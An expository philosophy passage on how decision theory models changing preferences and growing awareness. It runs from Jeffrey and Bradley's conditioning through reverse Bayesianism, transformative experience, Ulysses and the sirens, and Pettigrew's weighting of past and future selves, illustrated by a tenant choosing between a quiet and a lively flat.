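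The second model, Jeffrey conditioning, is for evidence that leaves the agent uncertain. The theorist divides the possibilities into cells A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and experience changes the probabilities of the cells. Bradley gives the example of a hay fever sufferer whose friend may serve lunch outside. Suppose eating outside is better than eating inside by 5 if there is little pollen and worse by 5 if there is a lot. If the sufferer gives little pollen a probability of 0.2, eating outside has an advantage of 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3. If the forecast raises that probability to 0.7, the advantage becomes 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. He now hopes to eat outside, though he is still unsure about the pollen and dislikes sneezing as much as before.

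In generalised conditioning, the desirabilities of the cells can change as well as their probabilities:

q(X) = Σ p(X given Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · q(Aᵢ given X), both summed over all the cells.

Suppose the two cells are "I spend most evenings in company" and "I spend most evenings alone". Ana thinks she is equally likely to sign either lease. She would have company with probability 0.8 in the lively flat and 0.2 in the quiet one. At first, solitude has a desirability of 3 and company −3. Then she comes to like company and these two values swap, while all her probabilities stay the same.

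| | Probability | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively flat and company | 0.4 | −2 | 4 |
| Lively flat and solitude | 0.1 | −1 | −7 |
| Quiet flat and company | 0.1 | −7 | −1 |
| Quiet flat and solitude | 0.4 | 4 | −2 |

Each row that includes company rises by 6, and each row that includes solitude falls by 6. Before the change, the lively flat has a desirability of 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−1) = −1.8 and the quiet flat 0.2 × (−7) + 0.8 × 4 = 1.8. Afterwards, the lively flat's desirability is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−7) = 1.8 and the quiet flat's is −1.8, so Ana's preference between the leases reverses. Her conditional attitudes stay the same. Both before and after the change, the lively flat is better by 5 if she has company, and the quiet flat is better by 5 if she is alone.

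The change can also be reversed as long as no cell's probability falls to zero. The model can therefore represent someone who prefers solitude every winter and company every summer, a pattern that was hard to explain as learning.

Bradley proved that we can represent a change as generalised conditioning if the agent's rankings before and after it both meet Bolker's conditions, her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, and her conditional preferences given each cell stay the same. He doesn't claim that conditional preferences must always stay the same. If Ana also stopped minding noise when she came to like company, the quiet flat might no longer be better for evenings alone, and the two cells would be too coarse.

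*Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) reports Bradley's result that a theorist can always find a division into cells that turns the old pair of functions into the new pair, whatever the two pairs are. This makes the model very general, but by itself it rules out no change. If we used the four rows of the table as cells, we would have to supply all four new desirabilities ourselves, and the formula would do little more than average them. The model is informative only if we have a reason, independent of the change we want to explain, to think that a few cells are enough.

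### Preferences gained or lost

Ana may also have had no preference before. For such cases, Bradley represents an agent by a set of pairs of functions, calling each pair an avatar. Each avatar is one way Ana could make up her mind, and she prefers X to Y only if every avatar does. If one avatar ranks a garden flat above the quiet flat and another ranks it below, Ana has no preference between them. She can gain a preference by dropping an avatar, and lose one by adding an avatar that disagrees with it. This does not help with possibilities she has never conceived of, since every avatar needs an attitude to the same propositions.

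### Reversing a single preference

Grüne-Yanoff compares Bradley's model with a logic of preference revision by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. His example is a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After sampling the menus again, she comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. If she wants to remain consistent, at least one of her other preferences must change too. There are three possible new orders:

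- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

Hansson represents a ranking as a set of ordered pairs, each pairing a better option with a worse one. When the agent adopts a new preference, she should switch to a consistent ranking that differs from the old one in as few pairs as possible. The first two orders reverse two of the diner's three original preferences, while the third reverses all of them, so Hansson's method rules out the third. The theorist can also mark some preferences to keep as long as possible.

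Grüne-Yanoff argues that Bradley's model is unrealistic because it starts from new desirabilities for every cell. His favourite lunch place has 23 items on the menu, and he might change his mind about two of them without having any idea what number to give the other 21. He also objects that the model leaves out an important part of how preferences change, which is how one reversal leads to others. In the restaurant example, the three restaurants are themselves the cells, so the formula only returns the desirabilities we put in, and the model allows all three new orders.

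Third, the model ignores information already in the agent's preferences. Grüne-Yanoff argues that people should not change more preferences than they need to, because changing them takes effort, because they embody past thinking that one may have forgotten, and because plans and personal identity depend on them. Bradley's model includes no measure of how similar two rankings are. It also cannot represent someone who prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C, since every avatar with the first two preferences also prefers A to C. Such a person has one fewer preference to give up, so a single change can be the smallest where two would tie for someone with all three preferences.

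Grüne-Yanoff's fourth criticism is that adding a measure of similarity could lead to bad advice. He tries two measures. The first counts how many options get a new desirability, and the second adds up the sizes of the changes. All three restaurant orders are equally far from the original on the second measure. The first gives the same answer as Hansson's method for three restaurants, but not if a fourth is added at the bottom of the list. Moving the Afghan restaurant from first to last then changes only one desirability but reverses three comparisons, when reversing two would have been enough. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that comparisons are what matter, since the diner has to give them up.

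The first two criticisms seem right about the restaurants. The fourth is less convincing, because Hansson's method counts every reversal equally. If the diner hardly cared whether she ate Afghan or Bangladeshi food, reversing that preference should count as a smaller change than reversing a strong one. Minimal change can also be the wrong aim. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, turning against one may be a good reason to turn against the other, and the third order may be the most sensible. Grüne-Yanoff accepts this and concedes that Hansson's method does not easily accommodate such reasons.

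He also concedes that the method deals poorly with preferences that depend on other preferences, which matters more for Ana. Suppose all we know is that she now prefers company to solitude. Her old preference for the quiet flat is consistent with this, so Hansson's method lets her keep it. Bradley's formula reverses it, because she is more likely to have company in the lively flat. Bradley's model is better when something basic changes and affects many other preferences, while Hansson's is better when a single new comparison conflicts with old ones. Neither model explains why Ana came to like company, because the theorist has to specify the first change in both.

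### Less definite probabilities

Unlike Savage's axioms, Bolker's do not yield a unique probability function. If v(T) is zero, we can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + 0.1v, where v is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number without changing the ranking. For example, before Ana's taste changed, solitude and company each had a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 3 and −3. After this transformation, solitude has a probability of 0.65 and a desirability of about 2.3, and company has a probability of 0.35 and a desirability of about −4.3. We cannot determine from Ana's ranking which description is right.

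We can replace 0.1 with other numbers, as long as no probability falls to zero or below. If a proposition had a desirability of −1,000, for example, 0.1 would be far too large. This is why the probabilities become unique if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. But it seems odd that learning how likely Ana thinks she is to have company should depend on whether she can imagine things getting better and worse without limit. We can also make the probabilities unique by asking her directly which of two propositions she thinks more likely.

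This disadvantage is smaller than it appears. Savage gets a unique probability only by using a utility that does not vary with the state, and we have seen that this can give the wrong answer about Ana. Without that assumption, we could multiply the probability of each state by a different number. In Jeffrey's theory, once we fix the zero and the unit of desirability, one number determines how all the probabilities change, because Ana also ranks news about the states themselves.

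### Predicting one's own choice

If "I sign the quiet lease" is a proposition like any other, Ana must give it a probability while she is still deciding. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a deliberating agent cannot do this. One of their arguments is that if we offer Ana a bet that she will sign, she can win it by signing, so the odds she accepts do not show how likely she thought she was to sign. Levi also argued that if she is sure she will choose rationally, she must give a probability of zero to every option she judges worse. Those options would then no longer be open to her, so she would have nothing left to decide.

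The philosophers James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend such probabilities. Joyce argued that an agent can have beliefs about what she will do even though her decision helps to make them true. In reply to the argument from bets, Hájek said that an agent can have a belief even when a bet is a bad way to measure it. This seems right, since Ana could tell a friend that she will probably take the quiet flat and still mean to think about it overnight. Levi's argument is stronger at the moment of choice, but even then Ana may doubt that she will act on her best judgement.

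Spohn and Bolker put a related puzzle to Jeffrey. Suppose Ana decides to sign the quiet lease and becomes certain that she will. "I sign the quiet lease" now has a probability of 1, so its desirability must equal that of a logical truth. She seems to have become indifferent to what she decided to do.

Bradley answers that the puzzle comes from confusing her attitudes before the decision with her attitudes after it. At first the quiet lease has a desirability of 1.8 and the lively lease −1.8. If she becomes 90 percent sure that she will sign the quiet lease, its desirability falls to 0.36, because signing it would hardly be news, and the lively lease's desirability falls to −3.24. The difference is still 3.6, so her reason for choosing the quiet flat is as strong as before. Once she is certain that she will sign the quiet lease, she has no alternative left to compare it with. Jeffrey added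 that her indifference is then "predicated on the very fact that you are enacting" the choice.

Beliefs about acts are still sometimes hard to separate from beliefs about their effects. Bradley points out that he is less likely to take the bus if he learns that it will make him late, and that seeing a well-informed person take the bus is evidence that it will be on time. His rules for revising beliefs assume that the two kinds of belief are independent, and he concludes that applying the rules requires judgement.

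Ana can choose a lease without settling the dispute. The values of 9.2 and 8.0 depend on how likely a flip is given each lease, and she could take those probabilities from a study of other tenants without estimating how likely she is to sign either lease. But to evaluate the news "I will come to like company", she needs probabilities for her own acts. With the original utilities, if she thinks she is equally likely to sign either lease, this news has a desirability of about 8.2, and the news that her taste will stay the same has one of about 8.9. If she is 90 percent sure she will sign the lively lease, the figures are about 8.9 and 6.0, so she should hope her taste will change. If Levi and Spohn are right, she has no definite preference between these two pieces of news until she has chosen where to live.

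## What if the new preference could not have been foreseen?

So far, Ana has been able to name every taste she might have next year. She may not know whether she will come to like company, but she can say that the lively flat would be worth 9 to her if she did. But if she can name a taste and has no idea what a flat would be worth to someone who had it, some cells of her decision table are blank. If she has never thought of a taste, the table has no column for it.

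### Experiences whose value is unknown beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people facing some important decisions cannot assign values to all the outcomes in advance. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, such as tasting durian. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what someone fundamentally cares about. Having a first child is often transformative in both ways.

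Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. According to Paul, the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it would be like for her, which she cannot know beforehand. The experience may also change the tastes she would judge it by. She therefore cannot assign a utility to becoming a parent. Without that utility, she cannot compare the expected utilities of her options, even if she knows how likely she is to conceive. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally on another basis, such as whether she wants to discover who she would become.

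Critics reply that we can estimate how good something will be without knowing what it will be like. After hearing from parents who used to resemble her, the woman might conclude that parenthood would be worth 9 to her with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Its expected utility is then 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8. This is Savage's usual remedy of including the unknown value in the description of the states. She can also use higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable her own judgements are. If she has usually enjoyed new experiences more than she expected, she should raise her estimate.

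Paul answers that the woman doesn't know which parents she resembles, and that someone who decides such a matter from statistics alone has stopped deciding from her own point of view. The first point is a reason for her to use a wide spread of estimates, which expected utility can handle. The second is a reason to dislike deciding this way, but it doesn't show that no estimate is possible. A more serious difficulty is that parenthood may have given parents the tastes they judge it by. Their testimony is therefore good evidence about whether she would be glad afterwards, but not about whether the change is worthwhile according to her present tastes.

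Ana can fill in blank cells this way too, but only for a taste she knows to ask about.

### How a state space grows

Suppose a neighbour tells Ana that some tenants on the lively street come to like anonymity, wanting a crowd outside but nobody to talk to. Ana had never thought of this, but she understands it at once. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, would call her earlier unawareness non-radical, like that of a cook who forgets to ask how salty a dish will be. Unawareness is radical when a person could not have imagined the thing she is unaware of, such as a flavour she has never experienced.

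In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence only rules possibilities out. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, let the state space grow. Their states are functions that assign a result to every available act, like the four states we built from Ana's two leases and two tastes. Adding a third taste gives 3² = 9 states, five of them new. Adding a third flat with the original two tastes splits each old state in two, giving 2³ = 8 states. Ana might also learn that the quiet flat could make her like company, which she had thought impossible. This adds no states, but some that had zero probability now have a positive probability.

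Karni and Vierø give historical examples of all three kinds of discovery. Columbus could not have included a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. Fermi's nuclear chain reaction was a new way to produce two familiar results, electricity and explosions. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, without realising that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls.

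When new states appear, their probability has to come from somewhere. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, called reverse Bayesianism, every old state gives up the same fraction of its probability. If the new states get a total probability of ε, then

P_new(s) = (1 − ε) · P_old(s), for every old state s.

Suppose again that Ana's lease does not affect her taste, and that she gave probability 0.7 to liking quiet and 0.3 to liking company. If she now gives 0.1 to liking anonymity, the other two fall to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so their ratio is still 7 to 3. The name "reverse Bayesianism" fits because ordinary Bayesian learning would undo this change. If Ana later ruled out liking anonymity, she would divide 0.63 and 0.27 by 0.9 and return to 0.7 and 0.3.

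The rule doesn't determine how likely the new taste for anonymity is or what utilities go with it. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that it leaves the new probabilities partly open, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. Ana still has to supply the utilities. If she decides that the quiet flat would be worth 3 to someone who likes anonymity and the lively flat 8, the quiet lease is worth 7.14 and the lively lease 5.75, so she should still sign the quiet one.

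Her old utilities, however, cannot change, because Karni and Vierø assume that an agent's ranking of lotteries stays the same as her awareness grows. If Ana was indifferent between living in a lively flat while liking company and some lottery over her other outcomes, she must still be indifferent after she hears about anonymity.

### Savage's theorem with changing lists

Karni and Vierø's theory relies on lotteries with stated chances. Dietrich instead extends Savage's theorem, which does not use them. In each context, such as a particular moment, the agent has a list of outcomes, a list of states and a ranking of acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. The lists can omit possibilities or treat several as one. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may not think of a tsunami, or may think of one without considering which direction it would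 come from.

Dietrich states six axioms modelled on Savage's. He proves that they hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every context and her utilities and probabilities change by three rules:

- For outcomes that stay on the list, each new utility is a·u + b, where u is the old utility, a is positive, and a and b are the same for all of them.
- For events that the agent conceives in both contexts, the new probabilities are proportional to the old ones, as in reverse Bayesianism.
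- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have a probability that never depends on the context. It must be possible to divide the world into such events with each as improbable as we like.

If there is only one context, the theorem reduces to Savage's.

Under the first rule, Ana's utilities of 10, 9, 4 and 2 could become 21, 19, 9 and 5, but not 10, 4, 9 and 2. Dietrich proves that an agent ranks two outcomes the same way in every context where she conceives of both.

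Utilities can still change by more than a choice of units. Suppose Ana has three different outcomes in mind on each of three occasions:

| Occasion | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Utility of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 2 | Not conceived |
| Second | Not conceived | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | −5 | 1 | Not conceived | 3 |

Any two rows share only two outcomes and rank them the same way, so the first rule allows all three rows. But if we choose units so that b, c and d match, the two values of a still differ. So how much Ana prefers b to a can depend on what else she has in mind.

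The rule also covers only outcomes that stay on the list. Suppose Ana first thinks of taking up the cello, and "a quiet flat" splits into "a quiet flat with thick walls" and "a quiet flat with thin walls". If the old outcome was worth 10, the new ones could be worth 12 and 11 with every other utility unchanged, even though any quiet flat must have either thick or thin walls. Dietrich describes a stricter version in which the utility of a coarse outcome is a weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it covers. But he finds it hard to imagine how someone could evaluate outcomes as if she already drew distinctions she has not thought of. His doubt seems reasonable, but without the stricter version we cannot tell whether Ana has noticed something about flats or has come to like quiet ones more.

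### Which ratios should stay the same?

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) gives two examples that challenge reverse Bayesianism. In the first, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you give "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5 each. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the ratio of those two probabilities has to stay the same, they must still be equal, so the probability that the other tenant is singing must be zero.

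We could keep only the ratio between Bob and the landlord. The probabilities might then become 0.4 for each of them and 0.2 for the other tenant. But Mahtani's second example has the same structure and needs a different answer. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You realise that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. The probability of heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability you give to Stonehenge should come only from the lion's share. Keeping heads and the lion equally likely would make you think that a fair coin was more likely to land tails than heads.

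Before you thought of the new possibility, your probabilities were the same in both examples, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that you already had attitudes to possibilities you had not consciously considered. For example, you would be astonished to learn of another tenant if you had often stayed in the flat, but not if you were visiting for the first time. But she sets aside transformative experiences and radically new concepts, so her explanation may not apply to a taste that Ana could not have imagined.

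Roussos (2024) replies in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that we should separate two stages. The agent first revises her picture of what is possible and then extends her beliefs to the new picture. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second.

Ana faces the same choice of ratios. If her 0.7 came from a study in which 70 percent of tenants kept their tastes, learning about anonymity gives her no reason to lower it. The 0.1 for anonymity should come entirely out of the 0.3 for a flip, which gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the study had instead compared only people who like quiet with people who like company, 0.63, 0.27 and 0.1 would make more sense. Ana has to remember where her probabilities came from, and her state space does not include that information.

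Becoming aware of a new possibility can also change someone's relative confidence in the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* describes a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she had to work late. He concludes that they are having an affair. When another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for him, he becomes less confident that they are having an affair, relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends. Similarly, physicists changed their relative confidence in hypotheses about the speed of light when Einstein introduced special relativity.

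The same thing can happen when you only divide a possibility you already knew about. Steele and Stefánsson imagine that you expect to see a film that is in French or German and is either a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that its language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You now consider a thriller more likely, relative to a comedy, than you did before, although you have thought of no new kind of film.

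One could defend the rule by splitting the change into two steps: awareness grows first, leaving the ratios alone, and then separate learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second step would be odd, spontaneous and hard to justify. They also consider the reply that "they are having an affair" is a different proposition once the party is a possibility. They object that the rule would then lose most of its interest, because it could survive any counterexample.

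In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) weaken the rule by allowing a discovery to eliminate some of the old states. This helps when a discovery refutes an old belief, but in the surprise party example an affair becomes less likely without becoming impossible. Steele and Stefánsson seem more accurate in concluding that the ratio of two possibilities' probabilities should stay the same when the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them. Ana's discovery may be relevant. If her neighbours' tastes changed in ways they never expected, hers may be less stable than she thought, and liking company may become more likely relative to liking quiet.

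### A state for everything else

Ana could prepare for surprises by adding a catch-all state, "I will have a taste I have not thought of". She might base its probability on how often her tastes have surprised her before. If she gives it 0.1 and shrinks the others in proportion, the quiet flat's expected utility is higher by 0.63 × 6 − 0.27 × 7 = 1.89, not counting the catch-all. She has no utilities for that state, but she may not need them. The lively flat is the better choice only if its utility under the unknown taste would exceed the quiet flat's by more than 1.89/0.1 = 18.9. Under the tastes she knows, the flats differ by only 6 or 7. If she thinks an unknown taste would not make the difference nearly three times as large, she should sign the quiet lease.

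But if she gives the catch-all 0.5, a difference of just over 2.1 would change her decision, and she has no basis for ruling that out. Even in the easier case, she had to assume a limit on how much her flat could matter to her, which is a belief about a taste she is supposed to know nothing about.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense to the agent. To understand "none of the above", she would seem to need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract those she can name. They admit that this objection may prove too much, since people have beliefs about plenty of things they can't specify precisely. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against catch-alls fails. On her view, becoming aware of something always means becoming better able to tell possibilities apart. Ana can surely understand the sentence "my tastes may surprise me",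 so the catch-all's lack of a utility seems a bigger problem than whether it makes sense to her.

Karni and Vierø (2014) assign a utility, based on the agent's choices, to consequences that she cannot imagine and that may not exist. If Ana paid extra for a short lease because she feared surprises, we could describe her as giving the unknown a low utility. But that number would measure how she feels today about the unknown, and she could not use it to work out how much she will like either flat once she has the new taste.

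### States built from programs

We could also avoid asking Ana for a list of states. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) start with choices that resemble simple computer programs, such as "if my friends stay in town, sign the lively lease, else sign the quiet one". The condition after "if", called a test, is either true or false. The agent ranks these programs, and the ranking may be incomplete. They prove that if the ranking meets certain axioms, we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities so that the agent prefers programs with higher expected utility.

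The states reflect the agent's own descriptions, which may differ from an observer's. Blume, Easley and Halpern discuss an experiment on lung cancer treatment in which 18 percent of people preferred radiation to surgery when they read how many patients survive, and 44 percent did when they read how many die, although the figures were equivalent. In this theory "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" can be different tests, so a person who treats them differently need not violate the axioms. Ana could likewise respond differently to "I will come to like company" and "I will stop liking quiet".

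She also no longer has to rank contradictory acts, because no program she can write describes one. But she can only write programs with the tests she has. In an earlier version of the paper, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) say they take the language of tests as fixed, just as Savage took the states as fixed. Before she spoke to her neighbour, Ana could not have written "if I come to like anonymity, sign the lively lease". In the 2021 version, they mention that adding tests could model a change in the agent's view of the world, but they do not develop the idea. The theory therefore explains where states come from, but not how an agent gets new ones.

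### Changes that remain out of reach

Growing awareness is different from changing tastes, and theories of growing awareness largely exclude changes of taste. Suppose Ana has always preferred a dinner with friends to a concert. She takes up the cello, which she had never considered, and a year later she prefers the concert. She could imagine both evenings all along, so her new preference violates Dietrich's first rule and Karni and Vierø's condition on lotteries. If she had foreseen the change, she could have written it into the states or treated it as a proposition in Jeffrey's theory, but it came from playing the cello, which she had not thought of doing.

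Tastes often change this way, and Paul has this kind of change in mind when discussing experiences that both teach people something new and alter what they care about. Afterwards, Ana can construct a state space that includes the cello and her love of concerts. It may explain her choices well, but it could not have helped her when she signed the lease. At that point she could have given some probability to a surprise, and perhaps guessed how much was at stake, but she could not have used any theory discussed here to work out which flat would suit her better after the surprise.

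## Which preferences should decide when change is foreseen?

Even if Ana foresees every taste she might have, she still has to decide which should count. Suppose again that her taste will flip with probability 0.3 whichever lease she signs. She can commit to the quiet flat today, or take the flexible contract and choose next year. If she takes the flexible contract, she will choose the quiet flat with probability 0.7 and the lively one with probability 0.3.

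| | Judged by today's taste | Judged by the taste she has at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the quiet flat | 10 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 |
| Leave the choice open | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7 |

Committing is better by 1.8 if we judge by her taste today, but leaving the choice open is better by 2.1 if we judge by the taste she has at the time. The two columns rank the options in opposite orders even though they use the same states, probabilities and utilities. So far we have mostly used the right-hand column, without defending that choice.

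### Ulysses and the sirens

In some cases the left-hand column is plainly the right one. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses must sail past the sirens, whose song makes sailors want to land on their island, where they die. He wants to hear the song and get home, but he knows that once he hears it he will want to land. Suppose his utilities are as follows:

| | Before the song | During the song |
|---|---|---|
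| Hears the song and sails home | 10 | 5 |
| Takes another route home | 6 | 2 |
| Lands on the island | 0 | 12 |

A myopic Ulysses picks the plan he now likes best, which is to sail past the Sirens and go home, and ignores that he will change his mind. When he hears their song, he steers for the island and dies.

A sophisticated Ulysses starts from the last choice and works backwards. If he is free to steer when he hears the song, he will land, because he will then value landing at 12 and sailing past at 5. Setting out unbound is therefore worth 0 to him now, not the 10 he would get if he sailed past. Taking another route is worth 6. Having his crew tie him to the mast is worth 9, which is 10 minus 1 for the discomfort, so he chooses to be tied, as he does in Homer.

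A resolute Ulysses decides to sail past unbound and does so, even though by then he would rather land, so he gets the full 10.

Spohn (2009) traces the debate over these rules in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*. In 1955, Robert Strotz mainly wanted to show how much damage myopia does, and sophisticated choice dominated the discussion after him. In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond treated the problem more generally and briefly mentioned something like resolute choice, which he called precommitment. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed and defended resolute choice in 1990.

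The best argument for resolute choice comes from cases where Ulysses has no ropes to bind him. A sophisticated Ulysses then takes the other route to protect himself against his later taste. A resolute Ulysses would hear the song and get home, an outcome that the sophisticated Ulysses would also prefer to the other route, both by his taste before the song and by his taste during it.

During the song, however, Ulysses's tastes give him no reason to keep to the plan. Spohn points out that resolute choice makes sense only if the earlier and later Ulysses are one person who can bind himself by deciding, rather than independent players in a game, since one player cannot commit another. People can often bind themselves this way, as when they resolve to leave a party by midnight, but a sailor who can't should be tied to the mast.

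If Ana judges by today's taste, she faces the same three possibilities. A myopic Ana sees no need to commit, because she assumes she will take the quiet flat next year anyway. A sophisticated Ana commits, and a resolute Ana keeps the flexible contract but takes the quiet flat even if she has come to like company. But coming to like company is not much like being enchanted by sirens, and it is not obvious that she should protect herself against it.

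### One tree for two situations

Spohn argues that the usual models leave out what we need to tell such cases apart. He calls an agent's options, probabilities and utilities at one moment a local decision model. A global decision model is a tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, with a local model attached to every choice. Unlike an ordinary decision tree, which lists only the options at each choice, a global model lets the agent's beliefs and tastes differ from one choice to the next. We can draw both Ana's problem and Ulysses's as global models. Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice are rules for finding the right option from the tree.

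Spohn's thesis is that no rule of this kind can always be right, because one tree can fit two situations that call for different choices. His first example involves a change of belief:

| | Ill, or train leaves at 8 | Healthy, or train leaves at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the treatment, or go to the station early | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse the treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

In one example, a man thinks he has a 0.5 chance of having a disease. The treatment works well but has unpleasant side effects for anyone who is healthy. Taking the treatment has an expected utility of 0, compared with −4 for refusing it. He can first take a test that costs almost nothing. The test has a 0.25 chance of showing that he is ill, a 0.25 chance of showing that he is healthy, and a 0.5 chance of showing nothing. Testing first has an expected utility of 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, so he should take the test.

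In the other story, a man knows that tomorrow's train leaves at either 8 or 11, and thinks the two equally likely. He can write both times down tonight. If he doesn't, he has a 0.25 chance of remembering only the 8 o'clock train, a 0.25 chance of remembering only the 11 o'clock one, and a 0.5 chance of remembering both. His beliefs may change in exactly the same way as the patient's, but he should prevent the change by writing the times down.

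This example does not quite work. Spohn's tree assumes the agent is certain that he will never become sure of something false. This assumption holds for the medical test, but forgetting a train time is not evidence about the timetable. If the man remembers only the 11 o'clock train, the train is still as likely as not to leave at 8, judged by his beliefs tonight. The expected utility of not writing the times down is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−4) = −1. With the right probabilities in each tree, the right choice maximizes expected utility in both stories.

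The second example, a change of taste, is harder. A man prefers one option to another, with utilities of 1 and 0. He can fix this preference now, or wait, in which case it has an even chance of reversing. In one story, he is reading a travel agency's brochure in the evening and wants to book a €3,000 trip. He can decide now to book it in the morning, or sleep on it. In the other story, he is about to walk down a street of hawkers selling ornate goods that he thinks are worth less than €5. He can ignore them, or listen and risk being talked into buying something. Spohn thinks it reasonable to sleep on the trip, because brochures are seductive, and to ignore the hawkers. But both stories have the same decision tree, so a rule that uses only the tree must recommend waiting (sleeping on the trip or listening to the hawkers) in both cases or in neither.

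We could extend the tree into the past. Yesterday the first man presumably had no wish to spend €3,000 on a trip, and the second had no wish for ornaments, so a rule that counts yesterday's tastes could favour caution in both cases. But someone who is rarely excited by anything may have learned to trust moments of excitement, and may reasonably book the trip even though they had no wish for it yesterday.

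Spohn suggests that the missing information is whether the person regards a later situation as superior or inferior for making the decision. Learning usually makes it superior, while forgetting, emotional turmoil and seduction make it inferior. People disagree about some cases, such as excitement. Spohn does not work out how to add this judgement to the model.

His suggestion explains why Ana's case is harder than Ulysses's. If she thinks she would come to like company because she had got to know people, she may regard next year's Ana as the better judge and leave the choice open. If she thinks the change would come from loneliness wearing her down, she may prefer to commit. But her view of which Ana is the better judge may change with her taste, and then she has to decide whether today's view or next year's should count.

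### Averaging over tastes

Another possibility is to give some weight to both columns. The philosopher Phillip Bricker had already described a prudent life in such terms. According to Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, a prudent person acts so as to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, turns a similar idea into a rule. He treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The utility of a state is a weighted average of the utilities that these selves give to what happens in it:

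U(s) = Σ αᵢ · uᵢ(s), summed over the selves i, where the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

The agent then maximises expected utility, using only her present probabilities. Pettigrew treats beliefs differently from tastes because all the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if the agent uses the best-informed estimate she has. Their tastes differ, so a future self could complain if the agent's present tastes alone decided.

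In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She likes some freedom at work, so she now gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work 5. But she expects that police training would make her value conformity more and give police work a utility of 10. If she became a conservation officer, her tastes would not change. Suppose she ignores her past and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α. Police work is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), which is more than the 5 for conservation work if α is less than 5/7.

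For Ana, committing is worth 10α + 7.6(1 − α), and leaving the choice open is worth 8.2α + 9.7(1 − α). She should commit if α is more than 7/13, or about 0.54. With equal weights, committing is worth 8.8 and leaving the choice open is worth 8.95, so she should leave it open.

Pettigrew acknowledges that the rule's advice can depend on how finely the agent describes the states. He proposes describing them so finely that no further detail would matter to any past, present or possible future self. This is Savage's demand for completeness again, but it is harder to meet because Ana would have to include even things that don't matter to her yet, such as the thickness of the walls.

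### Putting two tastes on one scale

The average makes sense only if Ana's utilities under both tastes lie on one scale, as we stipulated when we introduced her two flats. Pettigrew compares ignoring this to averaging Celsius temperatures from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit temperatures from the other. If we double both utilities for an Ana who likes company, to 4 and 18, she should commit only if α is more than 0.7.

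Pettigrew objects to setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. In his example, Michael keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes the bottom of the scale and raises the utility of everything else, including lemon ice cream. But Michael does not come to value ice cream more just by thinking of something worse.

Another approach is to look for things whose value has stayed the same. Aneri may like chocolate ice cream exactly as much after her police training as before. But a complete outcome includes her job as well as her dessert, and she now values every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she used to. Replacing vanilla with chocolate still improves an outcome by the same amount, which gives her value scales from before and after the training a common unit but not a common zero.

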